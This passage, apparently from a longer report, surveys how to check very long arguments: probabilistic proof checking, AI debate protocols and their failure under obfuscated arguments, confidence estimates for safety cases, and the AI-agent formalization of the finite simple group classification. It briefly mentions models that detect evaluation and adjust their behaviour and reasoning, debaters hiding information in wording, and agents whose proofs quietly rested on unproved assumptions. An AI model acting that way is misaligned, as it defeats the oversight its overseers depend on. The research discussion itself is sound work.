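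In the PCP format, the author must also write down subtotals for many more values of each "digit", far beyond 9, and all of them must lie on a polynomial of low degree. A separate random test catches tables that do not. A false set of subtotals then disagrees with the true set almost everywhere. So the verifier picks a random value, almost certainly finds a false entry, and does the same at the next level until it reaches a term it can check directly. It reads 79 positions instead of a million, by Moshkovitz's formula. Repeating the whole construction reduces this number to a constant.

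This works only with a complete formal proof, because the additional values are meaningful only if the rule for checking the proof is a formula that accepts any number. A reviewer can judge whether test 3 was representative, but can't judge test 3½ because no such test exists. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) remark that using such methods on human judgement would require someone to "read the code" behind it. The author must also commit to the whole proof before learning which bits the verifier will read. People already use related methods for exact claims. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) point to the wide use of SNARKs, which are short proofs of computation that are secure against cheaters with limited computing power.

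### Debate

Debate still relies on human judgement but uses an opponent instead of the algebra. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in 2018 for supervising AI systems on tasks too complex for people to judge directly. One AI system, Alice, makes a claim and divides it into smaller claims that together support it. Her opponent, Bob, disputes one of them. Alice divides that one in turn, and they continue until they reach a claim simple enough for a human judge to decide. Whoever is right about this last claim wins.

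*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives code review as an example. Alice has written a large change to a program. Bob objects that one function returns the wrong value on a certain input, and Alice traces through the function to defend it. Bob disputes a single step, a library call. Alice cites the library's documentation, and Bob replies that the installed version behaves differently. The judge now only has to check how the installed version behaves and can ignore the rest of the code.

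Suppose each claim in Alice's argument depends on ten smaller ones, all of which must be true, and this continues for six levels. The argument then ends in a million leaves, which are claims a person can judge directly. Suppose also that exactly one of these leaves is false.

| How the judge looks for the false leaf | Leaves read | Chance of finding it |
|---|---|---|
| Reads leaves at random | 1,000 | 0.1% |
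| Follows an opponent who knows where it is | 1 | 100% |
| Follows an opponent who is guessing | 1 | 0.0001% |

An opponent who knows where to find the flaw needs six choices to lead the judge to it, but without that knowledge, the opponent can do no better than choose at random.

The best-known theorems about debate assume an informed opponent. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proved that if the debaters have unlimited computing power, a fast judge can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) works out how little the judge has to read. A computation can be represented as a network of simple gates, each with two inputs. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob points to one whose output doesn't follow from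 its inputs. If there are a million gates, Bob's pointer is 20 bits long. The judge reads the pointer and three more bits, for the gate's output and its two inputs. Doubling the size of the computation adds one bit to the pointer. The paper proves that for every question in PSPACE, the judge needs to read only a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the input's length. It leaves open whether this remains true for debaters with limited computing power.

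### When neither debater can find the flaw

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on trials in which human debaters argued about physics problems before human judges. They wanted judges who could follow an argument but not solve the problem, so they chose people who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics problem wrong.

Dishonest debaters found several ways to win, and Barnes and Christiano changed the rules to stop them. For example, a debater could use an ambiguous word early on and later choose whichever meaning was convenient. With AI debaters, the remedy is to save a copy of the debater when it makes a statement and let the opponent question the copy, which doesn't know how the debate continued. In the human trials, a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate could answer in place of the copy.

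They had no remedy for obfuscated arguments. Suppose, for example, that both debaters have run a test like the one with 2^8,050 and know that a 617-digit number with secret factors is not prime. Alice claims that it is prime. She divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that each range contains no factor. At least one of these ten claims must be false, but Bob can't say which unless he knows roughly where a factor lies. If he guesses a range, she divides it into ten smaller ones, and he can still say only that there must be a mistake somewhere.

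Barnes and Christiano didn't expect this trick to defeat debate, because a judge might learn to distrust arguments that look like it. They worried more about the physics arguments. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could build an obfuscated argument for every problem they had been studying, including ones about icebergs, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string, and these arguments looked like honest ones. In their recipe, the debater chooses a relevant subclaim that sounds like something an honest debater would assert and that has about a 50 percent chance of being true if the main answer is wrong. The debater then argues that the subclaim is true and that it implies the answer, and defends both of these claims in the same way.

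The recipe works by splitting a false claim F into two assertions, exactly one of which is false. The dishonest debater picks a statement A that neither debater can settle, then asserts "A" and "if A, then F". If A is true, the second assertion is false, because F is false. If A is false, the first assertion is false and the second counts as true. Barnes and Christiano show how to split each assertion again with the same effect. After twenty rounds, the argument has over a million leaves. Exactly one is false, and neither debater has any idea which.

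Honest arguments can also be long and depend on every step being correct, so a judge who distrusts all such arguments will reject some honest ones. Barnes and Christiano expanded two honest argument trees less than halfway, and each already had around 30 nodes. To side with the honest debater at a leaf, the judge often needed to be at least 99 percent confident, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to ask. Whether the argument is honest or obfuscated, one debater says it probably contains an error somewhere and the other disagrees. A spot check rarely distinguishes the two cases, because the step it examines is always correct in an honest argument and almost always correct in an obfuscated one.

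These trials were exploratory. Barnes and Christiano reported no success rates and had not systematically asked other experts to look for the flaws. But the tactic requires so little that there is no obvious reason it would work only in physics. They concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if checking randomly chosen branches would probably expose a flaw. That requires the argument to be either small or so robust that only many flaws together could make it fail. They also believed that many important decisions have no justification of either kind.

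One way around the problem is for Alice to write out the entire argument. Bob then reads every leaf and points to the false one, and the judge reads only that leaf. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) develops this idea. The approach would work for the tree above, since an AI model can read a million short claims, but a tree with twenty levels would have 10^20 leaves, far too many for either debater to write or read.

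### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues, who first released their protocol in 2025, changed who has to find the flaw. Alice is now the prover and Bob the estimator:

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob states how probable it is that the claim at issue is true.
2. Alice divides the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob assigns probabilities to the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
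4. Alice picks a subclaim to pursue and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4 with that subclaim until they reach a leaf, which the human judge decides.

At the start, Alice earns more the better her answer agrees with Bob's first probability. At each later level, her score depends on the difference between Bob's probability for a claim and what his probabilities for its parts imply. At the leaf, it depends on the difference between his probability for the claim and the judge's verdict. If Alice named the direction of the difference correctly, she gains its size from Bob. If she named the wrong direction, she loses the same amount.

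Suppose Alice's claim rests on ten leaves, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob says that exactly one is false and that each has a 90 percent chance of being true. This lets him give the main claim a probability of zero without contradicting himself. Alice has to show that he is wrong about some leaf. If she picks one and says that 90 percent is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so her expected gain is zero. If nobody can locate the flaw, Bob wins, whereas Alice would win in ordinary debate.

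This hurts an honest Alice. Suppose all ten leaves are true and Bob gives the same answer. Alice can pick any leaf, say that 90 percent is too low, and gain 0.1 points. But Bob has denied a true claim outright and loses only 0.1 points. With a hundred leaves, he would lose only 0.01.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require arguments to be stable. A step in an argument is ρ-stable if the following holds for every ε: when each subclaim's answer has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability

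ρ × ε

of being wrong. A claim that needs all ten of its subclaims has ρ = 10, because Bob can doubt each by only a tenth and still reject the whole. Now take the claim that most studies of a drug found it effective, when two thirds of them did. To overturn this majority, Bob has to doubt each favourable study by a quarter, so ρ = 4 however many studies there are. The stakes grow by a factor of ρ at each level, so that what Alice gains when she finally exposes Bob outweighs anything she lost earlier.

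The main theorem shows that if Alice knows a stable argument and the right answer to every subclaim in it, her expected reward is at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels, whatever Bob does. It also shows that for every strategy Alice might use, Bob has a strategy that limits her average reward to roughly 1/ρ^(d+1) times the share of questions she answers correctly. This upper bound doesn't require stability. The protocol rejects correct but unstable arguments because it cannot distinguish them from obfuscated ones.

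This result is weaker than it sounds. The guarantee against a dishonest Alice holds on average over many questions, so she may still lie successfully on a particular one. The bound on Bob's size contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per step, and for ten subclaims this factor is about a billion. The proof constructs Bob by repeatedly correcting his probabilities against the true answers, which nobody has, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that this procedure "cannot be run". The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, but training would have to find him.

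The main theorem in an earlier preprint of the proof was wrong because its definition of stability used conditional probabilities instead of the overall probability of each subclaim. Three researchers found the mistake, repaired it and became co-authors.

### Sampling instead of searching

Li and colleagues, including the three who repaired the theorem, published a simpler protocol in 2026. Alice divides her claim into subclaims and states whether each is true or false. If Bob shows that the step is too sensitive, meaning that its ρ exceeds a limit set in advance, Alice loses at once. Otherwise, without needing to know which subclaim is false, he picks one at random, with probabilities he calculates from the structure of the step, and the debate continues there.

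In the tree with a million leaves, where every subclaim has to be true, a false claim may have only one false subclaim under it. Bob picks that subclaim with probability 1/10 at each level, so his chance of following the false claims through all six levels is one in a million. Suppose instead that a claim stands if at least six of its ten subclaims are true, and that Alice says at every step that eight are. If the claim is false, at most five are true, so at least three of her eight must be lies. Bob picks one of the eight at random and hits a lie with probability at least 3/8. His chance over six levels is at least (3/8)^6, or about one in 360, and about 1,700 repetitions would catch Alice with 99 percent probability. His odds improve because a false conclusion now requires at least 729 false leaves.

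In general, Bob's chance per debate is at least 1/ρ^d. This guarantee holds for each question, whereas prover-estimator debate guarantees only an average. Honesty is also each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. In prover-estimator debate, Bob's best strategy depends on Alice's, possibly in a complicated way. Li and colleagues expect their kind of equilibrium to be much easier to reach in training. Bob can carry out his strategy because he only has to solve a standard optimization problem at each step.

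Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do much better if the only way to learn what people would judge is to ask them. A checker that must be right 99 percent of the time about the tree in which every leaf has to be true needs at least 980,000 human judgements, even with an honest Bob and unlimited computing power. This count includes any judgements that Bob needs to find the flaw. The result agrees with Barnes and Christiano's conclusion from their trials that random checks work only if an argument is small or robust.

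Checking a robust argument may not require an opponent. Chen and colleagues study a single untrusted prover whose computation consults human judgement many times. They cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no efficient protocol of this kind works for all such computations, since a result may depend on every answer being right. But if the result stays the same unless more than 1 percent of the answers are wrong, 500 random checks would miss a wrong result less than 1 percent of the time. The prover must also show that it asked the right questions, which is difficult when later questions depend on earlier answers. To address this, Chen and colleagues have the prover commit to checksums of all its questions and answers at the start.

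### What nobody has proved about real models

Every protocol that relies on human judgement assumes that the judge is right about all or most of the leaves. If people share a mistaken belief about what dangerous behaviour looks like, both debaters can learn to exploit it. The protocols of Brown-Cohen and of Li also assume that everyone accepts the rule for combining subclaims. In the safety case about break-ins, that rule was the false premise that every break-in requires a software flaw. A debate about the tests alone would never reach that premise, so it has to be one of the subclaims that Bob can attack.

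The theorems describe debaters that already play well, and no theorem shows that training a large model produces such debaters. Chen and colleagues point out that debate needs two models of equal ability, at least one of which argues for the truth. Irving, Christiano and Amodei had already acknowledged that debate depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, which may be true of some subjects and not others. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also list as an unsolved problem that debaters might hide information in the wording of subclaims. Experiments with language models have given some encouraging results, and researchers have sketched a safety case based on debate, but neither removes the need for these assumptions.

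We also don't know how many safety arguments are stable. "Most of the evidence suggests that the model is honest" could be stable, but "none of the thousand tools that the model can use lets it switch off its monitor" is not, because one exception makes it false. Asking several people about each tool would guard against mistakes in judgement, but it would not make the one bad tool easier to find. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove the precise parts of an argument in Lean and debate only those that rest on uncertain evidence. That would help if someone can state formally what it means for a tool to be harmless. If a person has to judge each tool, the surest method is still to check all thousand.

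## Theory: how much confidence a long argument can carry

A reviewer who checks all thousand tools can still misjudge one. How much this matters depends on how likely a mistake is and how much danger it would hide. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) combines these two quantities in a formula for the risk that remains after a safety argument.

### Risk estimates assume that the argument is sound

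Let X be the accident, and let A mean that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A),

where P(X | A) is the probability of the accident if the argument is sound. An expert who calculates a risk has found only P(X | A), because no argument can fully allow for its own mistakes. The people exposed to the risk care about P(X).

Suppose an argument puts the risk of an accident at one in a billion. The argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the risk is one in a hundred. The formula then adds two terms:

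- If the argument is sound: 0.999 × 0.000000001, or about one in a billion.
- If it is flawed: 0.001 × 0.01, or one in 100,000.

The total is about one in 100,000, and 99.99 percent of it comes from the possible flaw. Reducing the calculated risk to one in a trillion would barely change the total, but halving the chance of a flaw would halve it.

Nobody knows the chance of a flaw very well. Ord and colleagues looked at retractions of biomedical papers. Journals had retracted about 6 papers in 100,000, but a statistical model suggested that the figure would be between 1 and 10 in 1,000 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many serious flaws never lead to a retraction, so the rate of serious flaws is probably higher. For mathematics, *From Euler to Today* (Rivin, 2025) reports an automated search of more than 37,000 papers, which found error rates of 9.6 percent in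 numerical analysis and 6.5 percent in geometric topology. Such a search can raise false alarms, and an error need not ruin a paper, but these figures suggest that a one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw is an optimistic estimate.

For rare disasters, doubt about an argument raises the estimated risk, because a risk calculated at one in a billion could really be much higher but only very slightly lower. Ord and colleagues argue that the formula still doesn't rule out every action that can't be proved safe. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, but without a plausible mechanism, *not* dropping it seems just as dangerous, so the two risks cancel.

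### Two collider safety arguments

Ord and colleagues applied the formula to particle colliders, which some people feared could destroy the Earth. One fear was that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York State might create "strange matter" that would convert the whole planet into more of it. Physicists replied that cosmic rays cause similar collisions all the time and that the stars have survived them. From this they calculated a risk below two in a billion per year of operation.

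That calculation took about 30 steps. If each had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error was about 0.3 percent. The possibility of error would then add more risk than the calculated figure, unless the chance of harm if there was an error was below about one in 1.5 million.

The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw in the argument that it was safe. The Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because observers can exist only on planets that have survived, however rare those are. They corrected for this and still put the risk below one in a trillion per year, so the argument's conclusion held up.

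By 2008 the worry had moved to black holes at the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva. The main safety analysis, by Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano, had three layers:

1. Several physical theories imply that such black holes would decay almost at once.
2. If they didn't decay, they could be dangerous on Earth while those made by cosmic rays did no harm only if they quickly lost their electric charge. Known physics makes this combination unlikely.
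3. If they were both stable and neutral, they would either take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it or have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see.

Each layer matters only if the ones before it fail. Giddings and Mangano gave no probability of disaster, but *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano put it at less than 10^−40 at a conference. We can infer almost nothing about P(X) from that figure, because the chance of a mistake in the physics is so much larger.

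Ord and colleagues instead calculated how unlikely disaster would have to be if the safety argument had a serious error. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, then with 6.5 billion people alive, the overall probability of disaster must be below about 1.5 in 10 million. If only one in 10,000 arguments that look this good has a serious error, the probability of disaster given an error must be below 0.15 percent. They thought that nobody had justified so low a figure and that the safety report should not settle the question.

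This last number is the weakest part of their case. P(X | not A) is whatever a well-informed person would believe about the collider without the paper, because an error in the paper doesn't make the collider any more likely to create black holes. That probability could easily be far below 0.15 percent, but it is a separate judgement that someone has to defend.

### A thousand steps

If an argument has 1,000 steps, each with an independent 99.9 percent chance of being correct, the chance that all of them are correct is 0.999^1000, or about 37 percent. At 99.99 percent per step, it is about 90 percent. Reaching 99 percent requires an error rate of about one in 100,000 per step. In *Highly complex proofs and implications of such proofs*, Aschbacher (2005) considers it impossible to write out a very long and complicated argument without error, and asks whether such an argument is really a proof.

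The record of mathematics doesn't fit this model, which, taken literally, implies that most long proofs are worthless. One reason is that errors cluster. Suppose nine arguments in ten come from careful teams that get one step in 100,000 wrong, and the tenth comes from a careless team that gets one in a hundred wrong. The average step is still about 99.9 percent reliable, but a random thousand-step argument has an 89 percent chance of containing no errors. A reviewer who knows that each step is 99.9 percent reliable, but not how the errors are related, can conclude only that the chance of all thousand steps being correct is somewhere from zero to 99.9 percent.

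Clustering also lets one mistake do more damage. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) mentions that a sign error led to the retraction of three of the 722 mathematics papers OpenAI released in October 2026.

The other reason is that many flawed proofs have true conclusions. The published proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem was wrong although the theorem is true, as Cook notes in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (2026). *Accepted proofs* (Granville, 2023) describes several flawed proofs that mathematicians could correct because the plan behind them was robust. If 99 in 100 errors can be corrected without changing the conclusion, the thousand-step argument has a 63 percent chance of containing an error but only about a 1 percent chance of containing one that invalidates its conclusion.

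Nobody can count on being able to repair a particular flawed proof. The Fields medallist Vladimir Voevodsky published two papers with errors. According to Nautilus' *In Mathematics, Mistakes Aren't What They Used to Be*, he repaired one by taking a different route, but the main theorem of the other was false. He and his co-author had proved all the difficult cases without checking the simple one, and it took a quarter of a century to confirm the mistake. Mathematicians also usually try to prove things they already have good reason to believe, whereas a developer who writes a safety case may believe its conclusion mainly because the company needs it to be true. Ord and colleagues warn that wanting a particular answer can bias how people model a risk.

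### Two legs and what they share

A second argument for the same claim can greatly increase confidence in it. If two arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. Safety engineers call this combination a multi-legged argument.

Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, modelled a two-legged argument that a safety system fails less than once in a thousand demands. One leg is a test in which the system handled 4,602 demands without a failure, as judged by an oracle (whatever decides whether each response was correct). The other is a proof that the system meets its specification. The testing leg can fail if the oracle is wrong, and the proof leg if the specification is wrong.

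In one plausible example, each leg alone leaves a 12 percent doubt about the claim, and both together leave 4.5 percent. Multiplying the two doubts, as if the legs were independent, would give 1.4 percent. The example is fairly favourable because it assumes a 10 percent chance that the specification and the oracle are both wrong, whereas independence would make that chance 17.5 percent.

In practice the specification and the oracle often come from the same people's idea of what the system should do. Littlewood and Wright show how much this matters by fixing the doubt about the specification at 20 percent and varying only the oracle:

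| If the specification is wrong, the oracle is | Remaining doubt about the claim |
|---|---|
| always right | 0.022% |
| always wrong | 9.8% |

The evidence is the same in both rows, but the doubt is more than 400 times greater in the second.

A successful second leg can lower confidence slightly. Littlewood and Wright cautiously assume that any system will pass verification against a wrong specification. Under one of their parameter settings, a system has only an even chance of passing against a correct one, so a pass raises the probability that the specification is wrong from 20 to 33 percent. If the test oracle is nearly always wrong when the specification is, a pass also makes the test results less trustworthy. They leave open whether this ever happens when experts judge real systems.

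AI developers could build legs of this kind, for instance from tests of a model's behaviour and a review of its written reasoning. But if the model can tell when it is being evaluated and adjusts both its behaviour and its reasoning, the legs fail together. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) examined part of a safety case about cyber misuse in which every claim had to hold. It conjectures that the confidence this requires in each piece of evidence would be very hard to reach, and suggests that several diverse sub-arguments might do better.

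### The dispute over putting numbers on confidence

Littlewood and Wright wanted to understand how legs combine. Other researchers have proposed methods for grading real safety cases, in which assessors rate each piece of evidence and a calculation turns the ratings into a level of confidence in the main claim. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, a 2016 NASA report with a journal version in 2017, Graydon and Holloway tried to make twelve such methods produce absurd results, and succeeded with nine. The other three had no worked example that they could adapt, so the lack of an absurd result is little evidence that those methods are sound.

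In one method's example, a system's safety depended on having a complete list of its hazards. When Graydon and Holloway cut the confidence in completeness from 99.9 to 0.1 percent, the calculated confidence in safety fell only from 90.0 to 86.4 percent. In another method, support for the main claim dropped only from 0.80 to 0.77 when there was good evidence about twenty hazards but almost none about one more. When they merged nineteen of the hazards into a single entry, without changing the system or the evidence, support dropped to 0.08. A questionnaire-based method could give top marks to a hazard list by two hopelessly incompetent engineers, because its questions covered whether information about their competence existed, not what that information was.

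They also found no trustworthy source for the numbers that assessors have to supply. One method needs nine probabilities and a further table for every reasoning step, so an argument of a thousand steps would take 9,000 estimates. In *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases*, Diemert and Weber (2026) modelled the effort that three methods require. Certus required the most decisions in the worst case but the least effort on average, so the effort depends heavily on the method.

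Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) gave the main reply in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*. In their approach, reviewers first look for objections and decide whether the argument is logically sound, and they calculate confidence only if it is. An argument with one nearly unsupported hazard would fail the logical review. The calculation also multiplies the result of each step by the confidence in its background conditions, such as the completeness of the hazard list. In Graydon and Holloway's example, this would give 0.09 percent confidence in safety instead of 86.4 percent.

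Bloomfield and Rushby used to recommend multiplying the confidence in all the claims that an argument needs. They have dropped this as a general rule because it always gives a very low figure for the main claim, which is the thousand-step problem again. For an argument that goes through separate hazards, they now take an average weighted by risk. With twenty equally serious hazards and 95 percent confidence about each, the average is 95 percent, but the chance that all twenty are under control is only 36 percent if the hazards are independent. The average estimates how much of the worry the argument has removed, not the probability that every claim is true.

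Their reply deals with the counterexamples fairly well, but it doesn't supply the evidence Graydon and Holloway mainly asked for, that different assessors get similar numbers and that higher numbers go with fewer accidents. Until that evidence exists, the numbers seem more useful for finding the weak parts of an argument than for deciding whether to deploy a system. Graydon and Holloway did not dispute the probability theory, though, and Bloomfield and Rushby themselves recommend a version of the argument-failure formula for estimating the overall risk.

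### What machine checking changes

Ord and colleagues split the soundness of an argument into three parts. The background theory must be adequate (T), the model of the particular situation must be adequate (M), and the calculations must be correct (C). If calculation errors are independent of the rest,

P(A) = P(T) × P(M | T) × P(C).

A proof assistant raises P(C). If its kernel works, every step is correct, so an argument of ten million steps is no more likely to contain an incorrect step than an argument of ten. However, the steps now share the assumption that the kernel works, and a bug in it could affect any of them.

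The benefit depends on where the flaws are. In the example at the start of this section, the argument had a one in a thousand chance of being flawed and a one in a hundred risk of an accident if it was. Perfect checking of the steps would have these effects:

| Chance of a flaw in the steps | Chance of a flaw in the theory or model | Risk before checking | Risk after checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 10 in a million | 1 in a million |
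| 1 in 10,000 | 9 in 10,000 | 10 in a million | 9 in a million |

The flaw that Tegmark and Bostrom found was in the model, so a proof assistant would have accepted the original calculation. It would also have accepted the yield calculation for the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954. The designers predicted 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out the contribution of lithium-7. Machine checking has a better chance of catching errors like the one that destroyed a NASA Mars probe in 1999, when one piece of software used imperial units and another was written for metric ones. Someone would still have to write the units into the formal statement.

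Checking the steps also doesn't make the remaining flaws less dangerous. The table assumes that all flaws are equally risky, but a faulty step often leaves the conclusion true, as in the repaired proofs, while an overlooked hazard may mean that the system is unsafe. So the flaws that survive machine checking could well be more dangerous, on average, than the original set. Reducing that danger requires something outside the proof, such as a second argument built on a different model or a reliable way to shut the system down.

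## Case histories: proofs accepted before anyone had read them in full

Mathematicians have several times accepted a proof that no single person had read in full. In most of these cases a computer has since checked every step, so we can compare the experts' beliefs with the results of the check. The largest case by far is the classification of finite simple groups, which about 100 people proved over some thirty years.

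### How a hundred people divided one proof

A group is a set of transformations that contains the reverse of each one and the result of doing any two in a row. The 24 rotations of a cube form a group, and so do the rearrangements of a deck of cards. Finite groups break down into simple groups, much as whole numbers break down into primes. According to the classification theorem, every finite simple group is one of the following:

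- a cyclic group with a prime number of elements;
- an alternating group (half of all rearrangements) on at least five objects;
- a member of one of 16 infinite families "of Lie type", built over finite number systems;
- one of 26 exceptions called sporadic groups, the largest of which, the Monster, has about 8 × 10^53 elements.

The hardest part is to prove that no simple group is missing from the list. Mathematicians suppose that some are missing and take the smallest one. This helps because all the smaller groups inside it break down into groups that are already on the list (Testa 2026, *CFSG*, lecture slides). They then sort the possibilities by what these smaller groups look like and deal with each case separately. Different teams could therefore settle different cases at the same time, but the theorem is proved only if every case is settled and the cases cover every possibility.

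For a long time nobody had a list of the cases that a proof of the classification of finite simple groups would have to cover. Remmert and Waldecker describe in *Big mathematics* how Daniel Gorenstein presented one in Chicago in 1972. He said which cases existing papers covered, which were open, and where he expected trouble. Participants told them that the plan looked good but completely unrealistic. Yet four years later the group theorist Jon Alperin wrote to a colleague that he felt "the ball game is over". New simple groups turned up throughout the period, so for most of it nobody could state the theorem precisely. The finished proof covered 10,000 to 15,000 pages in about 500 articles.

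### Who vouched for what

Reviewers of group theory papers had often not read them in full. Habgood-Coote and Tanswell's *Group Knowledge and Mathematical Collaboration* takes its evidence from a 2012 history by Alma Steingart. Paul Fong, reviewing a 260-page paper by Gorenstein and two colleagues, admitted that he had "neither read nor followed all of the details". Gorenstein made a similar admission about a 1969 paper by John Walter, an important contributor notorious for small errors. Asked about this in a 1981 interview, Gorenstein replied, "I said I couldn't. Neither could the referee." Steingart concludes that personal trust and reputation became part of how group theorists judged a proof.

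The group theorists who classified the finite simple groups knew that many of the papers contained mistakes. They called these "local errors" and expected that an expert could fix each one on the spot without discovering a new simple group, but Habgood-Coote and Tanswell point out that nobody said how large a local error could be. Habgood-Coote and Tanswell call a proof fixable if experts in the field could easily correct all its errors without substantial new mathematics. Surveyability depends on what a single reader can take in, but only a community could fix the classification, because it covers too many areas for one person. A proof can stop being fixable when the people who could fix it die.

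Group theorists trusted that someone would have noticed any larger error, because so many people were working on the classification from so many directions. That argument holds only if someone is looking for errors, can recognize them, has had enough time and would report them. The last condition is doubtful here, because mathematicians who find an error usually write to the author instead of publishing it. A colleague asked John Thompson, who won a Fields Medal for his part in the classification, to imagine that St Peter would not let him into heaven until he found a simple group that everyone had missed. Asked whether he would ever find one, Thompson said "absolutely not".

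The argument from numbers was already wrong when people were making it. In a 1982 book, Gorenstein dated the completion of the proof of the classification of finite simple groups to February 1981, though an earlier draft had said August 1980. But the case of the quasithin groups, one of the main branches of his plan, rested on an unpublished, partial treatment that turned out to be faulty. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed this gap in 2004, in 1,221 pages. The theorem was true, but it had lacked a proof for more than twenty years after experts declared it proved.

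Habgood-Coote and Tanswell argue that the group theorists knew the completed proof collectively, as NASA's staff collectively know how to build a space shuttle. Each contributor understood some of the parts, and a few people (one estimate is a dozen) knew in fair detail how the parts fitted together. Even Gorenstein was vague about the proof's length. He put it at 5,000 to 10,000 pages in 1980, and he and two co-authors later put it at 10,000 to 15,000.

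This kind of knowledge is lost when the people who hold it are gone. Some of the necessary results had never been written down, because everyone in the field knew them. Gorenstein warned in 1983 that the proof could become lost in old journals, and in 2015 Smith said, "We could die, or we could retire, or we could forget." Steingart calls this danger "uninvention", a term from research on whether people could forget how to make nuclear weapons.

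Gorenstein, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon had by then spent decades on a second-generation proof, meant to gather everything in one place, correct the local errors and show how the parts connect. Its estimated length was 3,000 to 4,000 pages in 1994 and 6,000 to 7,000 when Thomas (2015) interviewed Solomon for *Rewriting the enormous theorem*. Gorenstein died in 1992 but is still listed as an author on volumes from 2018. The new proof has its own list of errata, and at this length it is hardly more surveyable than the old one. Its main benefit is probably that a future expert could repair it without having known the people who wrote it.

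### Twenty-four days in October

The odd-order theorem was the first part of the classification of finite simple groups to be checked by a proof assistant. Walter Feit and John Thompson proved it in 1963 in 255 pages. It implies that every finite simple group except the cyclic ones has an even number of elements. Georges Gonthier's team finished a formal proof in 2012 after more than six years, according to Microsoft's *Theorem Proof Gains Acclaim*. At that rate, formalizing the whole classification was out of reach. In a discussion in the Zulip Chat Archive (2024), a member of the Lean community considered it hopeless to ask people to formalize the classification and suggested it as a standard challenge for AI.

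Axiom Math took up this challenge in October 2026 and finished within the month. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that dozens of AI agents, directed by the company's mathematicians and engineers, produced about 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. They followed the original proof, not the second-generation one. The most detailed account is a Chinese-language article by 机器之心, *数十agent，24天挑战数学界巨型工程，还揪出40年前漏洞* (2026). The team began with a map of 108 milestones and about 380 tasks. Some agents split theorems into smaller ones, some searched for existing results, some wrote proofs, and others reviewed statements and merged code. An agent that needed an unproved result could pass it to another agent.

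This is modular review on an enormous scale, and its typical problem appeared within days. An agent asked to prove that all groups of some kind have property P would prove that they have P if they also have property Q. Lean correctly accepted the proof, but nobody had proved Q. Axiom had to delete tens of thousands of lines that rested on such assumptions. Lean doesn't allow anyone to use the result in proving a theorem that doesn't assume Q unless they also prove Q, but an unfinished task can look finished until somebody tries to join the parts.

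The size of the code also caused trouble. A change to one basic theorem could force Lean to recheck everything that depended on it, so engineers had to build a system for sharing unchanged results. On 10 October the agents proved that the Monster is simple. On 13 October they wrote code all day but completed only one milestone task, because the remaining problems were too large and nobody could tell how much of each the agents had solved. The team then split the problems into smaller pieces and required the agents to explain how the pieces would combine into the original result.

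The literature was also larger than planned. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that the plan they first gave the agents listed 139 source works, while the finished project lists 715 papers and books. Lean's kernel has checked every step, although Axiom's repository describes the project's review status as self-assessed.

Most errors the agents found in the published papers were misprints, mistakes in tables or missing conditions. Axiom also counts 34 noteworthy deviations from the published proof, or about one for every 440 pages. One was in the volumes that closed the quasithin gap. A lemma there states that two quantities are equal, but for the group SL₂(5) one of them is 1 and the equation requires 2. Replacing the equation with an inequality makes the lemma true, but a later argument had used the equation, so the team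 also had to extend an earlier part of the proof to cover the affected cases. None of the 34 deviations changed the list of simple groups.

### The false step in the Unbalanced Group Theorem

The most serious of them was in a 1986 paper by Walter, the author whose work Gorenstein had been unable to follow. It concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which helps to identify a group from certain smaller groups inside it. Cook gives the definition that the theorem depends on. A normal subgroup is a part by which one can "divide" a group, and a simple group has none apart from itself and the trivial one. For a finite group G, let O(G) be its largest normal subgroup with an odd number of elements. An involution is a transformation t that undoes itself, and its centralizer C(t) consists of everything in G that gives the same result whether one does it before or after t. The group G is unbalanced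 if, for some involution t,

O(C(t)) is not contained in O(G).

The 120 rearrangements of five objects form an unbalanced group. Let t swap the first two objects. Then C(t) consists of the six rearrangements of the other three objects, each with or without the swap, twelve in all. The largest odd normal subgroup of C(t) consists of the three rotations of those three objects. The full group's only odd normal subgroup is the trivial one, which does not contain all three rotations. The theorem classifies the groups in which this can happen.

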